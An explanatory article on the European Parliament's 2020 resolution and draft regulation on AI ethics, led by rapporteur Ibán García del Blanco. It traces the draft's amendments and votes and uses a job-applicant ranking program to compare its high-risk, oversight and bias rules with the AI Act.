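# Ibán García del Blanco and the European Parliament's 2020 ethical framework for artificial intelligence

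## García del Blanco and the making of the 2020 resolution

Ibán García del Blanco is a Spanish socialist who sat in the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024. He was the rapporteur for a resolution that Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020. A rapporteur drafts a report for a committee and negotiates its text with the other political groups. In the resolution, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on the ethics of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies, and attached a complete text for that law. The attached text, the 2020 draft regulation, never had legal force. The EU's eventual law on AI was the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024.

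García del Blanco, a law graduate from León, was a local politician and a senator before he became chair of Acción Cultural Española, the public body that promotes Spanish culture abroad, in 2018. In the European Parliament he joined the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), became a vice-chair of the Legal Affairs Committee and coordinated his group's work in the special committee on AI.

### A request with a law attached

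With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws, which Parliament then amends and votes on. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all Parliament's members (353 of 705 in 2020) can request a proposal through a legislative-initiative resolution. The Commission may refuse, but it must give reasons. It may also agree and write something quite different. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had promised in 2019 to answer such requests with a legislative act, which made them more valuable but did not bind her on content.

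The EU already had voluntary ethical guidelines for AI, published in April 2019 by a group of experts that the Commission had appointed. They set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. The Commission endorsed the requirements and gave itself a year to see whether companies would comply or whether it would have to regulate, as Agence Europe reported in *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). In February 2020, the Commission published its White Paper on AI, a consultation document that suggested specific obligations for high-risk applications and a voluntary label for the rest.

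In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which García del Blanco's committee sent to the full chamber, members called the experts' principles a good starting point that "cannot ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly". They argued that common principles work only if they are law and somebody is responsible for checking compliance. Their argument rests on the guidance being voluntary, and the recitals contain no evidence of how firms had behaved since the guidelines came out. Members still preferred soft law wherever binding rules would be premature.

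### The agency that dropped out

García del Blanco's first draft dates from the spring of 2020. eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* lists its main elements as a full regulation, a European certificate of ethical compliance, and a new European Agency for Artificial Intelligence. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, Parliament had already asked the Commission to consider such an agency, and García del Blanco asked it to follow up. The agency he proposed would have supervised the application of the law, issued guidance, coordinated the national authorities, developed the certificate and kept up exchanges with civil society.

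At the first committee debate, on 12 May 2020, four groups questioned the proposed European artificial intelligence agency, according to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*: the centre-right EPP, the liberal Renew, the national-conservative ECR and the far-right ID. García del Blanco said he was ready to revise his text, as long as the objection wasn't merely about accounting. He told his colleagues that the only good reason to give up the agency would be that it added no value.

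Karen Melchior, a Danish member of the liberal Renew group, proposed deleting the agency and its list of tasks, according to *128 Amendments of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2020/2012(INL)* on Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's documents. In its place she suggested a new or existing EU body and named three candidates: the cybersecurity agency ENISA, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Ombudsman. Stéphane Séjourné, Renew's shadow rapporteur for the report, signed 142 amendments, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)*.

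On the agency the liberals largely got their way. The final resolution offers the same three bodies as examples, and wherever the agency used to stand there is now a formula about the Commission "and/or" whatever EU bodies "may be designated". Most of the agency's work survived. Somebody at EU level would still keep national risk assessments consistent, write binding guidelines for the authorities, design the application process for the certificate and act as a centre of expertise. Who that somebody would be, Parliament left to the Commission. (Strictly read, the formula doesn't even rule out a new agency.)

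The agency still appears in one place in the finished report, the explanatory statement, which the rapporteur writes and the committee does not vote on. There, García del Blanco wrote that establishing a European agency would harmonise the member states' legal and technical frameworks. He may have left this in by mistake, since other traces of the spring draft also remain there, or he may still have believed it.

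Parliament's view of a new EU agency for AI did not change afterwards. The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) shows that in December 2021 García del Blanco and four colleagues tabled an amendment to a paragraph that preferred a European AI Board to a "costly new EU Agency". Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss report adopted in European Parliament committee* reports that the special committee on AI kept that preference when it adopted its report in March 2022. Researchers continued to study the idea of an agency. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) consulted stakeholders, drew up terms of reference for a European agency for AI and compared it with the Board in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act.

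### What else changed on the way to the vote

The change with the widest effect was to limit the obligations to high-risk technologies. García del Blanco's draft had applied most of its duties to "any" artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies. Melchior proposed writing "high-risk technologies" instead throughout the text, and in the final version the whole chapter of obligations applies only to technologies with a significant risk of causing harm in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules. Members also added an exhaustive list of high-risk sectors and uses, which the draft had lacked, and were still negotiating its entries in September. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high-risk technologies...* describes how finance and insurance were added to the list of sectors and the environment was removed.

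The duties also became more modest. García del Blanco had wanted AI to narrow the gender gap, but the adopted Article 10 requires only that high-risk AI not increase it. He had also wanted national authorities to monitor the social effects of AI's "ubiquitous presence", including a decline in people's social skills, but the adopted text omits this. His draft required that humans be able to take back control "at any time". Andrzej Halicki of the EPP changed this to "when needed", as Parltrack's *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI related to 2020/2012(INL)* shows, and the final text uses his wording. On remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from features such as the face), the draft referred to public authorities responding to a national emergency. The committee widened this to "substantial public interest purposes".

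Melchior also proposed a right to seek redress for decisions by high-risk systems. Although other changes loosened the text, the final version broadened this right to cover any injury or harm that such systems cause in breach of the law.

Seven other committees sent opinions: Foreign Affairs, Internal Market, Transport, Civil Liberties, Employment, Environment and Culture. Alexandra Geese, who wrote the Internal Market committee's opinion, posted her draft online for public comment (Discuto, 2020). The opinions largely explain why the text grew from about thirty paragraphs to more than 140. Foreign Affairs, for example, added a call for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons that strike without meaningful human control. The Culture committee, where García del Blanco voted as a substitute, wanted schools to use only AI that an auditor had certified as ethical. His own committee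 softened this to "should aim to use".

Parltrack counts 1,489 amendments on the file across all the committees, and the compromises in Legal Affairs alone ran to 75 pages. The version that went to plenary still had faulty cross-references. Article 8 refers to Article 14 for the national supervisory authorities, which are in Article 18, and Article 16 relies on an "Article 7bis" that does not exist.

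### Who voted for it, and who did not

The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report on 1 October 2020 with 20 votes for, none against and 4 abstentions. The EPP, S&D, Renew, the Greens, the ECR and one member who belonged to no group voted in favour. Three of the four groups that had attacked the agency in May supported the report once the agency had been removed and the obligations covered only high-risk technology. Those concessions probably explain much of the consensus. The abstentions came from the three ID members, Gunnar Beck, Jean-Paul Garraud and Gilles Lebreton, and from Manon Aubry of the Left. The roll call doesn't give their reasons. ID's known objection had been to the agency, so it can't explain why the group's members abstained on a text without one.

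The European Parliament adopted the resolution in plenary on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). That is about 200 more votes in favour than Article 225 requires. If ID, a group of about 75 members, voted as it had in committee, it supplied most of the abstentions, but this is only an inference from three members' committee votes.

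Members also voted separately on six amendments and on two provisions of the 2020 draft regulation, splitting each provision into two parts. A split vote lets a group strike out some words without opposing the rest, so it is a fair sign of which provisions made members uneasy. One was the definition of "injury or harm", which covers hate speech, bias, lost job or educational opportunities, loss of privacy and any breach of EU law "that is detrimental to a person". The other was Article 10, on elections, disinformation, workers' rights and the gender gap. It is unclear which words the objectors wanted to remove, but both provisions extend the law well beyond product safety, into matters on which the groups disagree even when AI is not involved.

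### How García del Blanco saw the risks

García del Blanco opened his explanatory statement with a scene from the 1982 film *Blade Runner*. Rachael, who works for a maker of humanoid robots, tells the bounty hunter Deckard that he does not seem to think her company's work benefits the public. Deckard answers that the robots are like any other machine, either a benefit or a hazard, and that if they are a benefit, they are not his problem. García del Blanco wrote that public authorities cannot adopt this "professional cynicism" and have to secure the benefits as well as guard against the hazards.

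He used the same exchange to argue against self-regulation. He said that companies left to themselves aim at profit, while public institutions have to care about preventing discrimination, above all against women, and moving towards a fairer and more sustainable society. A critic could accept this and still ask why existing law on discrimination and data protection wouldn't be enough. Elsewhere in the report, members answered rather cautiously that there were "concerns" that those laws might no longer be fit for purpose.

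Later he turned to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels and their invented science of psychohistory, which predicts the course of whole societies. He thought no algorithm was close to that, and free will did not seem to be in danger "at the moment". He worried instead that decisions large and small would come out of "obscure and inaccessible mathematical formulas" that no citizen could question. Although he had begun with rebellious androids, he said very little about machines escaping control. He compared the coming change to the Industrial Revolution and expected it to reshape work, dealings with the authorities, personal relationships and life at home. The dangers he named were discrimination, opacity, surveillance and a single market broken up by 27 sets of national rules.

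He also expected regulation to bring economic benefits, arguing that trust in European AI would be an advantage in the world market. In the preamble to the adopted resolution, the European Parliament (2020) cited a study by its research service, which estimated that a common EU framework on ethics could bring €294.9 billion in additional GDP and 4.6 million additional jobs by 2030. Such precision is hard to credit, because in 2020 there was no such law anywhere whose effects economists could have measured. The projection also relied on a first-mover advantage, assuming that Europe would profit because no competing model of AI governance existed yet. García del Blanco also saw the timing as an advantage, and spoke of "a window of opportunity" in the S&D Group's statement on the plenary vote.

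### The two companion reports

Parliament adopted two other reports on AI the same day, both from the Legal Affairs Committee. García del Blanco's rules would apply before any harm occurred. The report by Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, covered liability afterwards, and Séjourné's covered who owns what goes into AI and what comes out of it. In the May debate, many members had complained that García del Blanco and Voss defined risky systems differently, but by the autumn both reports called for an exhaustive list of such systems.

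Voss's report was also a legislative-initiative resolution. He asked for strict liability, under which whoever operates a high-risk AI system pays for the damage it causes regardless of fault, and for compulsory insurance to cover it. His draft capped compensation at €10 million for death and €2 million for damage to property. The September compromise lowered the caps to €2 million for death or injury, and to €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that leads to economic loss. The committee vote was 23 to 0 with one abstention, according to the European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, and the plenary vote was 626 to 25 with 40 abstentions. García del Blanco's right to redress depended on this report because his own text has no amounts and no rules on who must pay.

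Séjourné's report asked for no specific law. *European Commission must address intellectual property and AI*, a note by the law firm CMS, described his draft as broadly in favour of intellectual property rights in AI technology. In the final version, Parliament called for an assessment of how AI affects these rights, rejected legal personality for AI and held that only humans can be inventors. It distinguished works that authors create using AI as a tool, to which existing copyright law still applies, from works that a machine produces autonomously, which might not qualify for copyright because originality is tied to a natural person. The report was the most contested of the three in committee, where it passed by 19 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. The plenary adopted it by 612 to 66, with 12 abstentions.

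Voss had wanted a liability regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state. In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed a directive, which member states would have had to put into national law, and left out his strict liability. Victims would still have had to rely on national rules about fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That leaves the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states have to transpose by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. However, victims have to show that the product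 was defective, and the directive does not create the strict liability that Voss had wanted for hospitals, transport companies and others that only operate the system.

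## How a technology would be classified, assessed and certified

Under García del Blanco's own draft regulation, each member state would name an independent public body as its supervisory authority to check technologies before they could do harm. The authority would decide whether a technology was high-risk, assess it against the law and certify it if it passed.

To see how this would have worked, suppose a software firm in Spain builds a program that ranks job applicants. A clothing chain in Germany buys it and interviews only the twenty top-ranked applicants.

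### What the law would have reached

Under Articles 2 and 3 of the text the European Parliament adopted, the law would have applied to AI, robotics and "related technologies", and to the software, algorithms and data they use or produce. It would have applied if anyone developed, deployed or used any part of the technology in the EU, wherever the servers were. If the Spanish firm moved to California and kept its German customer, the law would still cover the program.

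Related technologies included anything "capable of detecting biometric, genetic or other data", which, read literally, would include a kitchen thermometer. The broad definition had limited effect because most of the binding duties applied only to high-risk technologies. Other technologies had to respect EU law and fundamental rights under Article 5 and follow the governance standards that national authorities would set under Article 17. The AI Act has a narrower definition, centred on systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, but a similar reach outside the EU.

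The Spanish firm is the developer, because it controls how the program develops. The German chain is a deployer, because it runs the program and benefits from it. The Spanish firm is probably also a deployer when it sells the program, because the definition of deployment includes putting a technology on the market. A recruiter who only reads the ranking is a user. The applicants have no role. Under the AI Act, the Spanish firm would be the provider and the German chain would be the deployer.

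### Sector, use and severity

Under Article 4, a technology is high-risk if it carries a significant risk of harming people or society in a way that violates EU safety rules and fundamental rights. The authority would weigh the sector, the specific use and the severity of the harm. Severity depends on the extent of the harm, the number of people affected, the total value of the damage and the effect on society as a whole.

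An annex then lists eight sectors: employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, parts of the public sector, defence and security, and finance (with banking and insurance). Beside them are fourteen uses:

- recruitment
- marking and assessing students
- medical treatment
- lending
- "trading, brokering, taxation, etc."
- handing out public money
- public decisions that directly and significantly affect people's rights or obligations
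- elections and political campaigns
- self-driving vehicles
- traffic management
- waste management
- control of emissions
- producing and distributing energy
- autonomous military systems

(Members called this list exhaustive, which is hard to square with the "etc.")

A technology also has to match both a sector and a use on the list. The Commission had suggested such a double test in its White Paper, noting that healthcare is a risky sector but a flaw in a hospital's appointment system will not normally endanger anybody. It had also proposed exceptions, including recruitment, which would count as high-risk in any sector. Parliament kept the double test, dropped the exceptions and listed employment as a sector.

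The ranking program matches both lists if "employment" means hiring by any employer. If the word means the employment industry, such as staffing agencies and job centres, the program doesn't match, because the clothes chain belongs to retail, which is not a listed sector. Members can hardly have intended that, since it would also exclude most other hiring, but they didn't define the sectors. Even a match on both lists may not decide the classification, because the authority still judges severity under Article 14. It could presumably find that a minor recruitment tool poses no significant risk.

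The company does not decide how its program is classified. Members wanted classification always to follow from an "impartial, regulated and external ex-ante assessment", though the authority should take account of any assessment by the developer or deployer. To limit paperwork, they suggested using existing tools such as the impact assessments that companies already make under data protection law. But no article requires the Spanish firm to tell an authority that its program exists, or settles whether the Spanish or the German authority should classify it.

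In April 2021 the Commission proposed a different arrangement, which survives in the AI Act. It has a tier of banned practices, a tier of high-risk systems, transparency duties for certain others such as chatbots, and no new obligations for most other systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if it appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses under eight areas. Each entry combines a sector and a use, so nobody has to match two columns. Tools for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates are in Annex III, whatever the employer's industry.

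The provider applies these criteria to its own system. Under the final Act, the provider may also conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasons. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, such as the ranking program.

### Cases that fit the list badly

Waste management is one of the listed uses, but no listed sector obviously contains it. An incinerator that generates electricity might count as energy, but a town's refuse collection can't count as public sector, because a bracket limits that entry to asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary and social security. Members had removed the environment from the sectors during the September negotiations, and the waste management entry is probably left over from the earlier version. The law firm Burges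 Salmon summarised the plan as if a technology needed only a high-risk industry or a high-risk purpose to qualify, and gave waste management as an example of such a purpose. The entry would have an effect on that reading, but the reading ignores the word "cumulative" and would also make the hospital's appointment system high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act doesn't mention waste management.

The eight sectors also leave out political campaigning, including a party's use of AI to choose which voters see which advertisement. This omission matters more, because Article 10 of the 2020 draft regulation would have forbidden high-risk technologies to interfere in elections, and that ban would achieve little if campaign software could never be high-risk. The Commission left such software out of its own list in 2021. Negotiators later added systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people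 vote, and exempted tools that only help to organise a campaign.

Autonomous weapons easily meet both parts of the test, under defence and security, but the legal basis for regulating them is a problem. The 2020 draft regulation rested on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. National governments are mostly responsible for defence, and the treaty lets them protect their essential security interests in arms production and trade. A government would therefore have had a good case in court against letting a civilian regulator certify its army's drones.

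Still, the entry had a purpose, because a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own could not meet the requirement of human oversight. Compulsory assessment of such weapons would therefore have come close to the ban that members wanted internationally. Members also regretted that the Commission had ignored military uses in its White Paper, and in Article 20 they provided for a working group on security and defence. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded systems made exclusively for military purposes, and the AI Act's exclusion also covers defence and national security.

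A general-purpose chatbot has no particular sector or use, so an authority could not have classified it until somebody applied it to a specific task. If the clothes chain used a chatbot to rank job applications, the authority could identify the sector and the use. The chain might then become a developer, since Article 4 counts "creating a new application" for existing AI as development. It is unclear whether the chatbot's maker would also be responsible for that new application.

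Under the AI Act's clearer rule, whoever changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Act also has separate obligations for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which were missing from the 2021 proposal. Chatbot providers must ensure people know they are dealing with a machine, even when the system isn't high-risk. As the law firm COBALT points out, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, despite delays to other parts.

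### Changing the list

Members wanted a closed list so that authorities in all member states would apply the same risk test, which would let companies compete on equal terms and keep the single market from fragmenting. A small firm could also check the annex to see whether the law applied to it. However, if an authority found a dangerous technology that was not on the list, it could not classify it as high-risk.

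The remedy was to let the Commission update the annex through delegated acts. These are rules that the Commission adopts by itself, and that take effect unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects, in this case within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Under Article 14 the Commission would also keep a second list, of the actual technologies that authorities had identified as high-risk. Once Spain had classified the ranking program, the German authority could find it there. (The adopted text still has a slip at this point: Article 14 refers to Article 20 for the rules on delegated acts, which are in Article 21.)

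This would have made the annex less rigid than it looks. Members set no criteria for changing it and did not limit the Commission to adding new uses within the existing sectors, so the Commission could have added whole sectors, such as retail or the environment. That power may have been too broad, because the EU treaty allows delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and the choice of sectors to regulate seems essential. The power would have lapsed after five years, with no provision for renewal.

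Under the AI Act, the Commission can add, change or remove uses only within the eight areas, and any use it adds must pose a risk comparable to that of the uses already listed. Adding a new area requires a new law. The 2020 draft regulation would have given the Commission more discretion, at least on paper.

### Assessment and the certificate

Once the authority had classified the ranking program as high-risk, it would assess the program under Article 15 against the obligations in Articles 6 to 12, which range from human oversight to environmental sustainability. It would also monitor the program afterwards. The firm and the chain would have to be able to show that they complied with the safety and transparency rules. Where strictly necessary, authorities could ask for source code, development tools and data. Members compared this to depositing copies of publications in a national library.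 If the assessment was positive, the authority would issue a European certificate of ethical compliance under Article 16.

Members called the assessment mandatory, but no article forbids the firm from selling the program before it receives the certificate. The certificate also has no expiry date, and there is no procedure for withdrawing it, even though the firm may retrain the program every month on new applications. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

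One reason to have an outsider assess a technology is the asymmetry between those who employ AI and those who are subject to it, which members stressed in their report to the European Parliament's plenary. A rejected applicant, for example, cannot inspect the ranking, while the firm that can has an interest in finding that its own product treats everybody fairly.

The argument is good, but a single authority would have a daunting workload. It would classify technologies, assess the high-risk ones, monitor them, examine their environmental impact, investigate suspected breaches, advise small companies and run a forum for researchers, industry and civil society. Members asked governments for "sufficient funding" without estimating the amount. In its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which could easily mean thousands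 of products. The 2020 draft regulation has no deadline for a decision, so a decision on the ranking program might have taken a long time.

The Commission chose self-assessment for most of the systems in Annex III. It argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that internal checks followed by strong enforcement were a reasonable solution. Under the AI Act, the Spanish firm therefore checks its own program, draws up technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, registers the program in an EU database and adds the CE marking. The firm can then sell the program without an outside assessment. Some biometric systems do need an outside assessor, and AI in regulated products follows the product's existing procedure, which often involves one. National market surveillance authorities can later demand the documentation, order corrections or take a system off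 the market.

This is much easier to run, but a biased ranking program could reject people for years before any official looked at its file, which members had designed their procedure to prevent. On the other hand, many member states missed the AI Act's August 2025 deadline just for naming their authorities, so it is hard to believe they would have had inspectors ready for every high-risk technology in Europe.

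Developers, deployers and users of technologies that were not high-risk could also apply for the certificate. The authority could certify compliance with all the obligations or only with those that suited the technology. A company that sells a tool for scheduling interviews, for example, might have applied to reassure its customers. But the authority would have had to assess the tool first, so each voluntary application would have lengthened the queue. The AI Act has no close equivalent and encourages voluntary codes of conduct instead.

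Members also suggested that the certificate could be a condition for selling high-risk technologies to public bodies. A ministry could then not buy the ranking program without one. The suggestion appears only in the resolution, not in the articles of the draft law. The condition would add something only if companies could sell uncertified high-risk technology to private customers, which the articles do not rule out.

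### Coordination between the national authorities

Whichever EU body took over the dropped agency's tasks under Article 20 would have had little power over individual compliance assessments. It would help write the guidelines on how to carry them out, but would only "take note" of the results. If Spain certified the ranking program and Germany then found that it discriminated against women, no EU body could settle the disagreement.

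The AI Act has a procedure for such disputes. When one national authority acts against a system and another objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. A European AI Board brings the member states together. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and also has powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments that came into force in July 2026 expanded the Office's enforcement role. If the Spanish firm built the ranking program without a general-purpose model of its own, the national authorities would be responsible for it.

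### Reports of breaches, and the missing fines

Under Article 18, anybody who suspected a breach could go to the supervisory authority, which would have to carry out a compliance assessment to support people's right to contest decisions and seek redress. An applicant who thought the program marked women down for career breaks could have obtained an official investigation, but she would first have needed to know that a program had ranked her. Members wanted employers to tell applicants this in writing, but they put this in the resolution, not the draft law. The AI Act also allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to reassess the system.

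Articles 19 and 22 extended the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers to the new law. An engineer at the Spanish firm who reported skewed training data would have had protection against dismissal and other retaliation. The directive also protects people who learn of a breach while being recruited, so it could have helped the applicant too. The Commission did not include this rule in its 2021 proposal, but the final AI Act applies the same directive.

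The 2020 draft regulation contains no fines, but those who broke it could still have faced penalties. Article 18 tells member states to take "all measures necessary" to implement the law, and the EU's Court of Justice has held since 1989 that governments must punish breaches of EU law effectively even where the law itself has no penalties. Each country would have set its own scale, so a firm might have paid far more in one country than in another, even though the law was intended to prevent fragmentation.

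In 2021, the Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. The AI Act raises the maximum to €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and sets it at €15 million or 3% for breaches of the main duties on high-risk systems, such as the ranking program. In each case, the limit is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower for small and medium-sized companies.

For now, no authority can fine anyone for breaching those duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties when it entered into force on 27 July. The new date for stand-alone systems in Annex III, including those used in employment, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI embedded in products, it is 2 August 2028, according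 to the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope. Until December 2027, the Spanish firm can sell its program without a conformity assessment, though data protection and equal-treatment law already apply. After that, the high-risk rules will generally apply to programs already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

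## What high-risk technologies would have had to do

The supervisory authority would have checked each high-risk technology against Articles 6 to 12 of the 2020 draft regulation. Under most of the duties in these articles, such technologies "shall be developed, deployed and used in a manner that" achieves some result. The Spanish firm that built the ranking program, the German clothing chain that runs it and the recruiter who reads the list would therefore have shared nearly all the duties. In a recital, members made each of them responsible "to the extent of their involvement", but they rarely specified who had to do what. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider designs the system, manages its training data and documents it, while the deployer follows the instructions, keeps logs and appoints competent people to oversee it.

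(Article 5, the general rule for all technologies, mostly tells people to obey laws that already bind them, such as the data protection rules.)

### Human oversight

Article 7 requires "full human oversight at any time" and a way to regain full human control when needed, including by altering or halting the technology. A recital adds that a system's complexity must never stop its deployer or user from triggering a fail-safe shutdown or returning to an earlier, safe state. For the ranking program, that might mean an off switch and a saved copy of last month's version, both of which an inspector could easily test.

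It is much harder to say what "full" oversight means. Suppose the program scores 6,000 applications an hour. A recruiter who spends a minute on each can check 60, so the chain would need a hundred recruiters to keep up and would have no reason to buy the program. If a person had to approve every decision, Article 7 would come close to banning automation in the listed uses. The recital suggests a weaker reading, in which decisions "remain subject to" human review even if nobody reviews most of them. Somebody would monitor the overall results, look into complaints and step in when something went wrong. This is workable, but it makes the word "full" add very little. The phrase "at any time" is also awkward, because a passenger in a self-driving car cannot usefully take over half a second before a crash.

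The AI Act's wording is more modest. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The 2020 draft regulation doesn't mention this tendency, though it is probably the main weakness of any oversight rule. For example, a recruiter may have full control over a program but still approve its top twenty names every time.

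Such a failure is also hard to detect from paperwork. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's Futurium platform, gives the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be unable to show what the doctor saw or which version of the model was running. An inspector at the clothing chain could count how often recruiters depart from the ranking, but neither law specifies how often would be enough.

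In the resolution itself, the European Parliament was stricter about courts and public authorities. Members wrote that AI "should never replace humans in issuing judgments" and that decisions on bail or probation must always involve human judgement. They also opposed letting AI alone take public-sector decisions that directly and significantly affect people's rights. But one paragraph earlier they had asked for "meaningful human intervention" in decisions that AI takes in the exercise of public power, which suggests that such decisions are acceptable if a human checks them. They put neither rule into the articles, so a welfare office would only have had to meet the general duty in Article 7.

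The AI Act classifies systems that help judges to research or apply the law as high-risk, and one of its recitals reserves the final decision for humans. In 2020, members of Parliament wanted public authorities to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk technology for important decisions, but they put this only in the resolution and a recital, which were not binding. Article 27 of the AI Act makes such an assessment mandatory for public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness.

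Members were most specific about weapons. A human commander would define the mission, and people would have to be able to switch the system off if it exceeded that mission or began to escalate. A "black box" would record every data transaction, and any use of lethal force would require human intent. None of this is in the articles either, and the AI Act excludes military systems.

### Safety, errors and explanations

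Article 8 starts with ordinary engineering requirements: cybersecurity in proportion to the risk, a fall-back plan, and performance as reliable as a user can reasonably expect. It also requires that "all operations are reproducible". An authority could check this by rerunning a hundred old applications and comparing the scores. The firm would have to keep every version of a program that it retrains monthly, along with the inputs and any random numbers the program used. Even then, large models that run on many processors can give slightly different answers.

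The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and to log events automatically, and deployers must normally keep the logs for at least six months. An inspector can see from the logs what the system did to an applicant, but cannot necessarily make it do the same thing again, because the Act does not require reproducibility.

If a technology could not avoid occasional errors, it would have had to indicate how likely they were, as far as possible. The recitals suggest "disclaimer messages", so the firm might have satisfied the rule with a line under each ranking warning of possible mistakes. An error rate for each type of job would be much more useful to the recruiter. The AI Act requires something closer to this, since providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and when it may perform worse.

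The rule on explanations is the most troublesome. High-risk technologies had to be "easily explainable", although members conceded in the resolution that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output, and gave black-box algorithms as the example. Read strictly, the article would have kept many of the most capable models, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, out of every high-risk use. But its stated purpose is to allow "a review of the technical processes", which an auditor can do by examining the training data, tests and design choices without explaining each output. The recitals also let the degree of explanation vary with the context and the severity of the possible harm, provided that people can still contest the result. On this reading, the Spanish firm could have used a black-box model if it documented the model well and the chain could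 give a rejected applicant enough information to contest the decision. It is uncertain whether a supervisory authority would have accepted this reading.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This requirement is also vague, but it does not include the word "easily".

Developers would also have had to tell users that they were dealing with AI. This would have helped someone interviewed by a chatbot, but not an applicant whose CV the program ranked in the background, since she is not a user. In the recitals, members wanted citizens to know whenever they faced an automated decision and whether they could switch off personalisation. The AI Act covers both the interview and the ranking. It has a disclosure rule for chatbots, and it requires deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III to tell people when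 those systems make or help make decisions about them. The chain will have to tell its applicants about the program from December 2027.

Firms would have had to document their technologies "to the highest possible and applicable standards" and allow audits. The authority's conditional access to source code is based on the resolution and the recitals. Article 8 requires only that an authority be able to assess compliance, as a firm worried about trade secrets would surely have pointed out. The AI Act includes the power in an article, which allows an authority to see the code if it needs to, once tests and checks of the documentation have proved insufficient.

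Companies still lack most of the technical standards meant to turn the AI Act's general requirements into specifications engineers can follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others as still in development. The July 2026 amendments gave companies more time but left the requirements largely unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and objected that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. If she is right, the 2020 draft regulation would have been even harder to comply with, because its requirements used the words "full", "easily" and "all".

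### The duty to be unbiased

Under Article 9, high-risk technologies "shall be unbiased" and shall not discriminate. The draft defines discrimination in the usual legal way, as different treatment without an objective or reasonable justification, but it defines bias more oddly, as a "prejudiced personal or social perception" of people because of their personal traits. Software has no perceptions, so on a literal reading it could never be biased. A recital addresses this by calling software biased if, for example, it gives "suboptimal results" for a group because of such a prejudice. The authority would then have had to trace a bad result to somebody's prejudice, perhaps that of managers whose past hiring decisions the firm had used as training data.

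A technology must not discriminate on grounds including race, gender, pregnancy, disability, age, religion, political views, citizenship, economic status, education and criminal record. Education is a surprising entry for a law that covers recruitment, because almost every employer considers it. The ranking program could still favour applicants with a relevant degree under an exception for a legitimate aim that is proportionate and necessary. The recitals name "objective requirements for holding a professional occupation" as such an aim. But the exception applies only if no alternative would interfere less with equal treatment, so the chain would have to explain why it could not, for instance, give every applicant a short test.

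Even with a better definition, an absolute duty to be unbiased creates a mathematical problem. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and the chain interviews 20 people. Fifteen of the men and five of the women are suitable, perhaps because women have had fewer chances to gain the right experience. A perfectly accurate program picks all 20 suitable applicants, but it selects 30% of the men and only 10% of the women.

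The firm could equalise the rates by selecting ten men and ten women, but then five suitable men would miss out while five unsuitable women got interviews. A suitable man's chance of an interview would fall to two in three, while a suitable woman's would stay at 100%. The firm could equalise both the selection rates and the chances of suitable applicants only by rejecting at least six suitable men and two suitable women in favour of eight unsuitable people. The 2020 draft regulation does not indicate which program is unbiased. An authority in Spain could have preferred equal selection rates and one in Germany equal chances for suitable applicants, unless the EU's binding guidelines had settled which to use.

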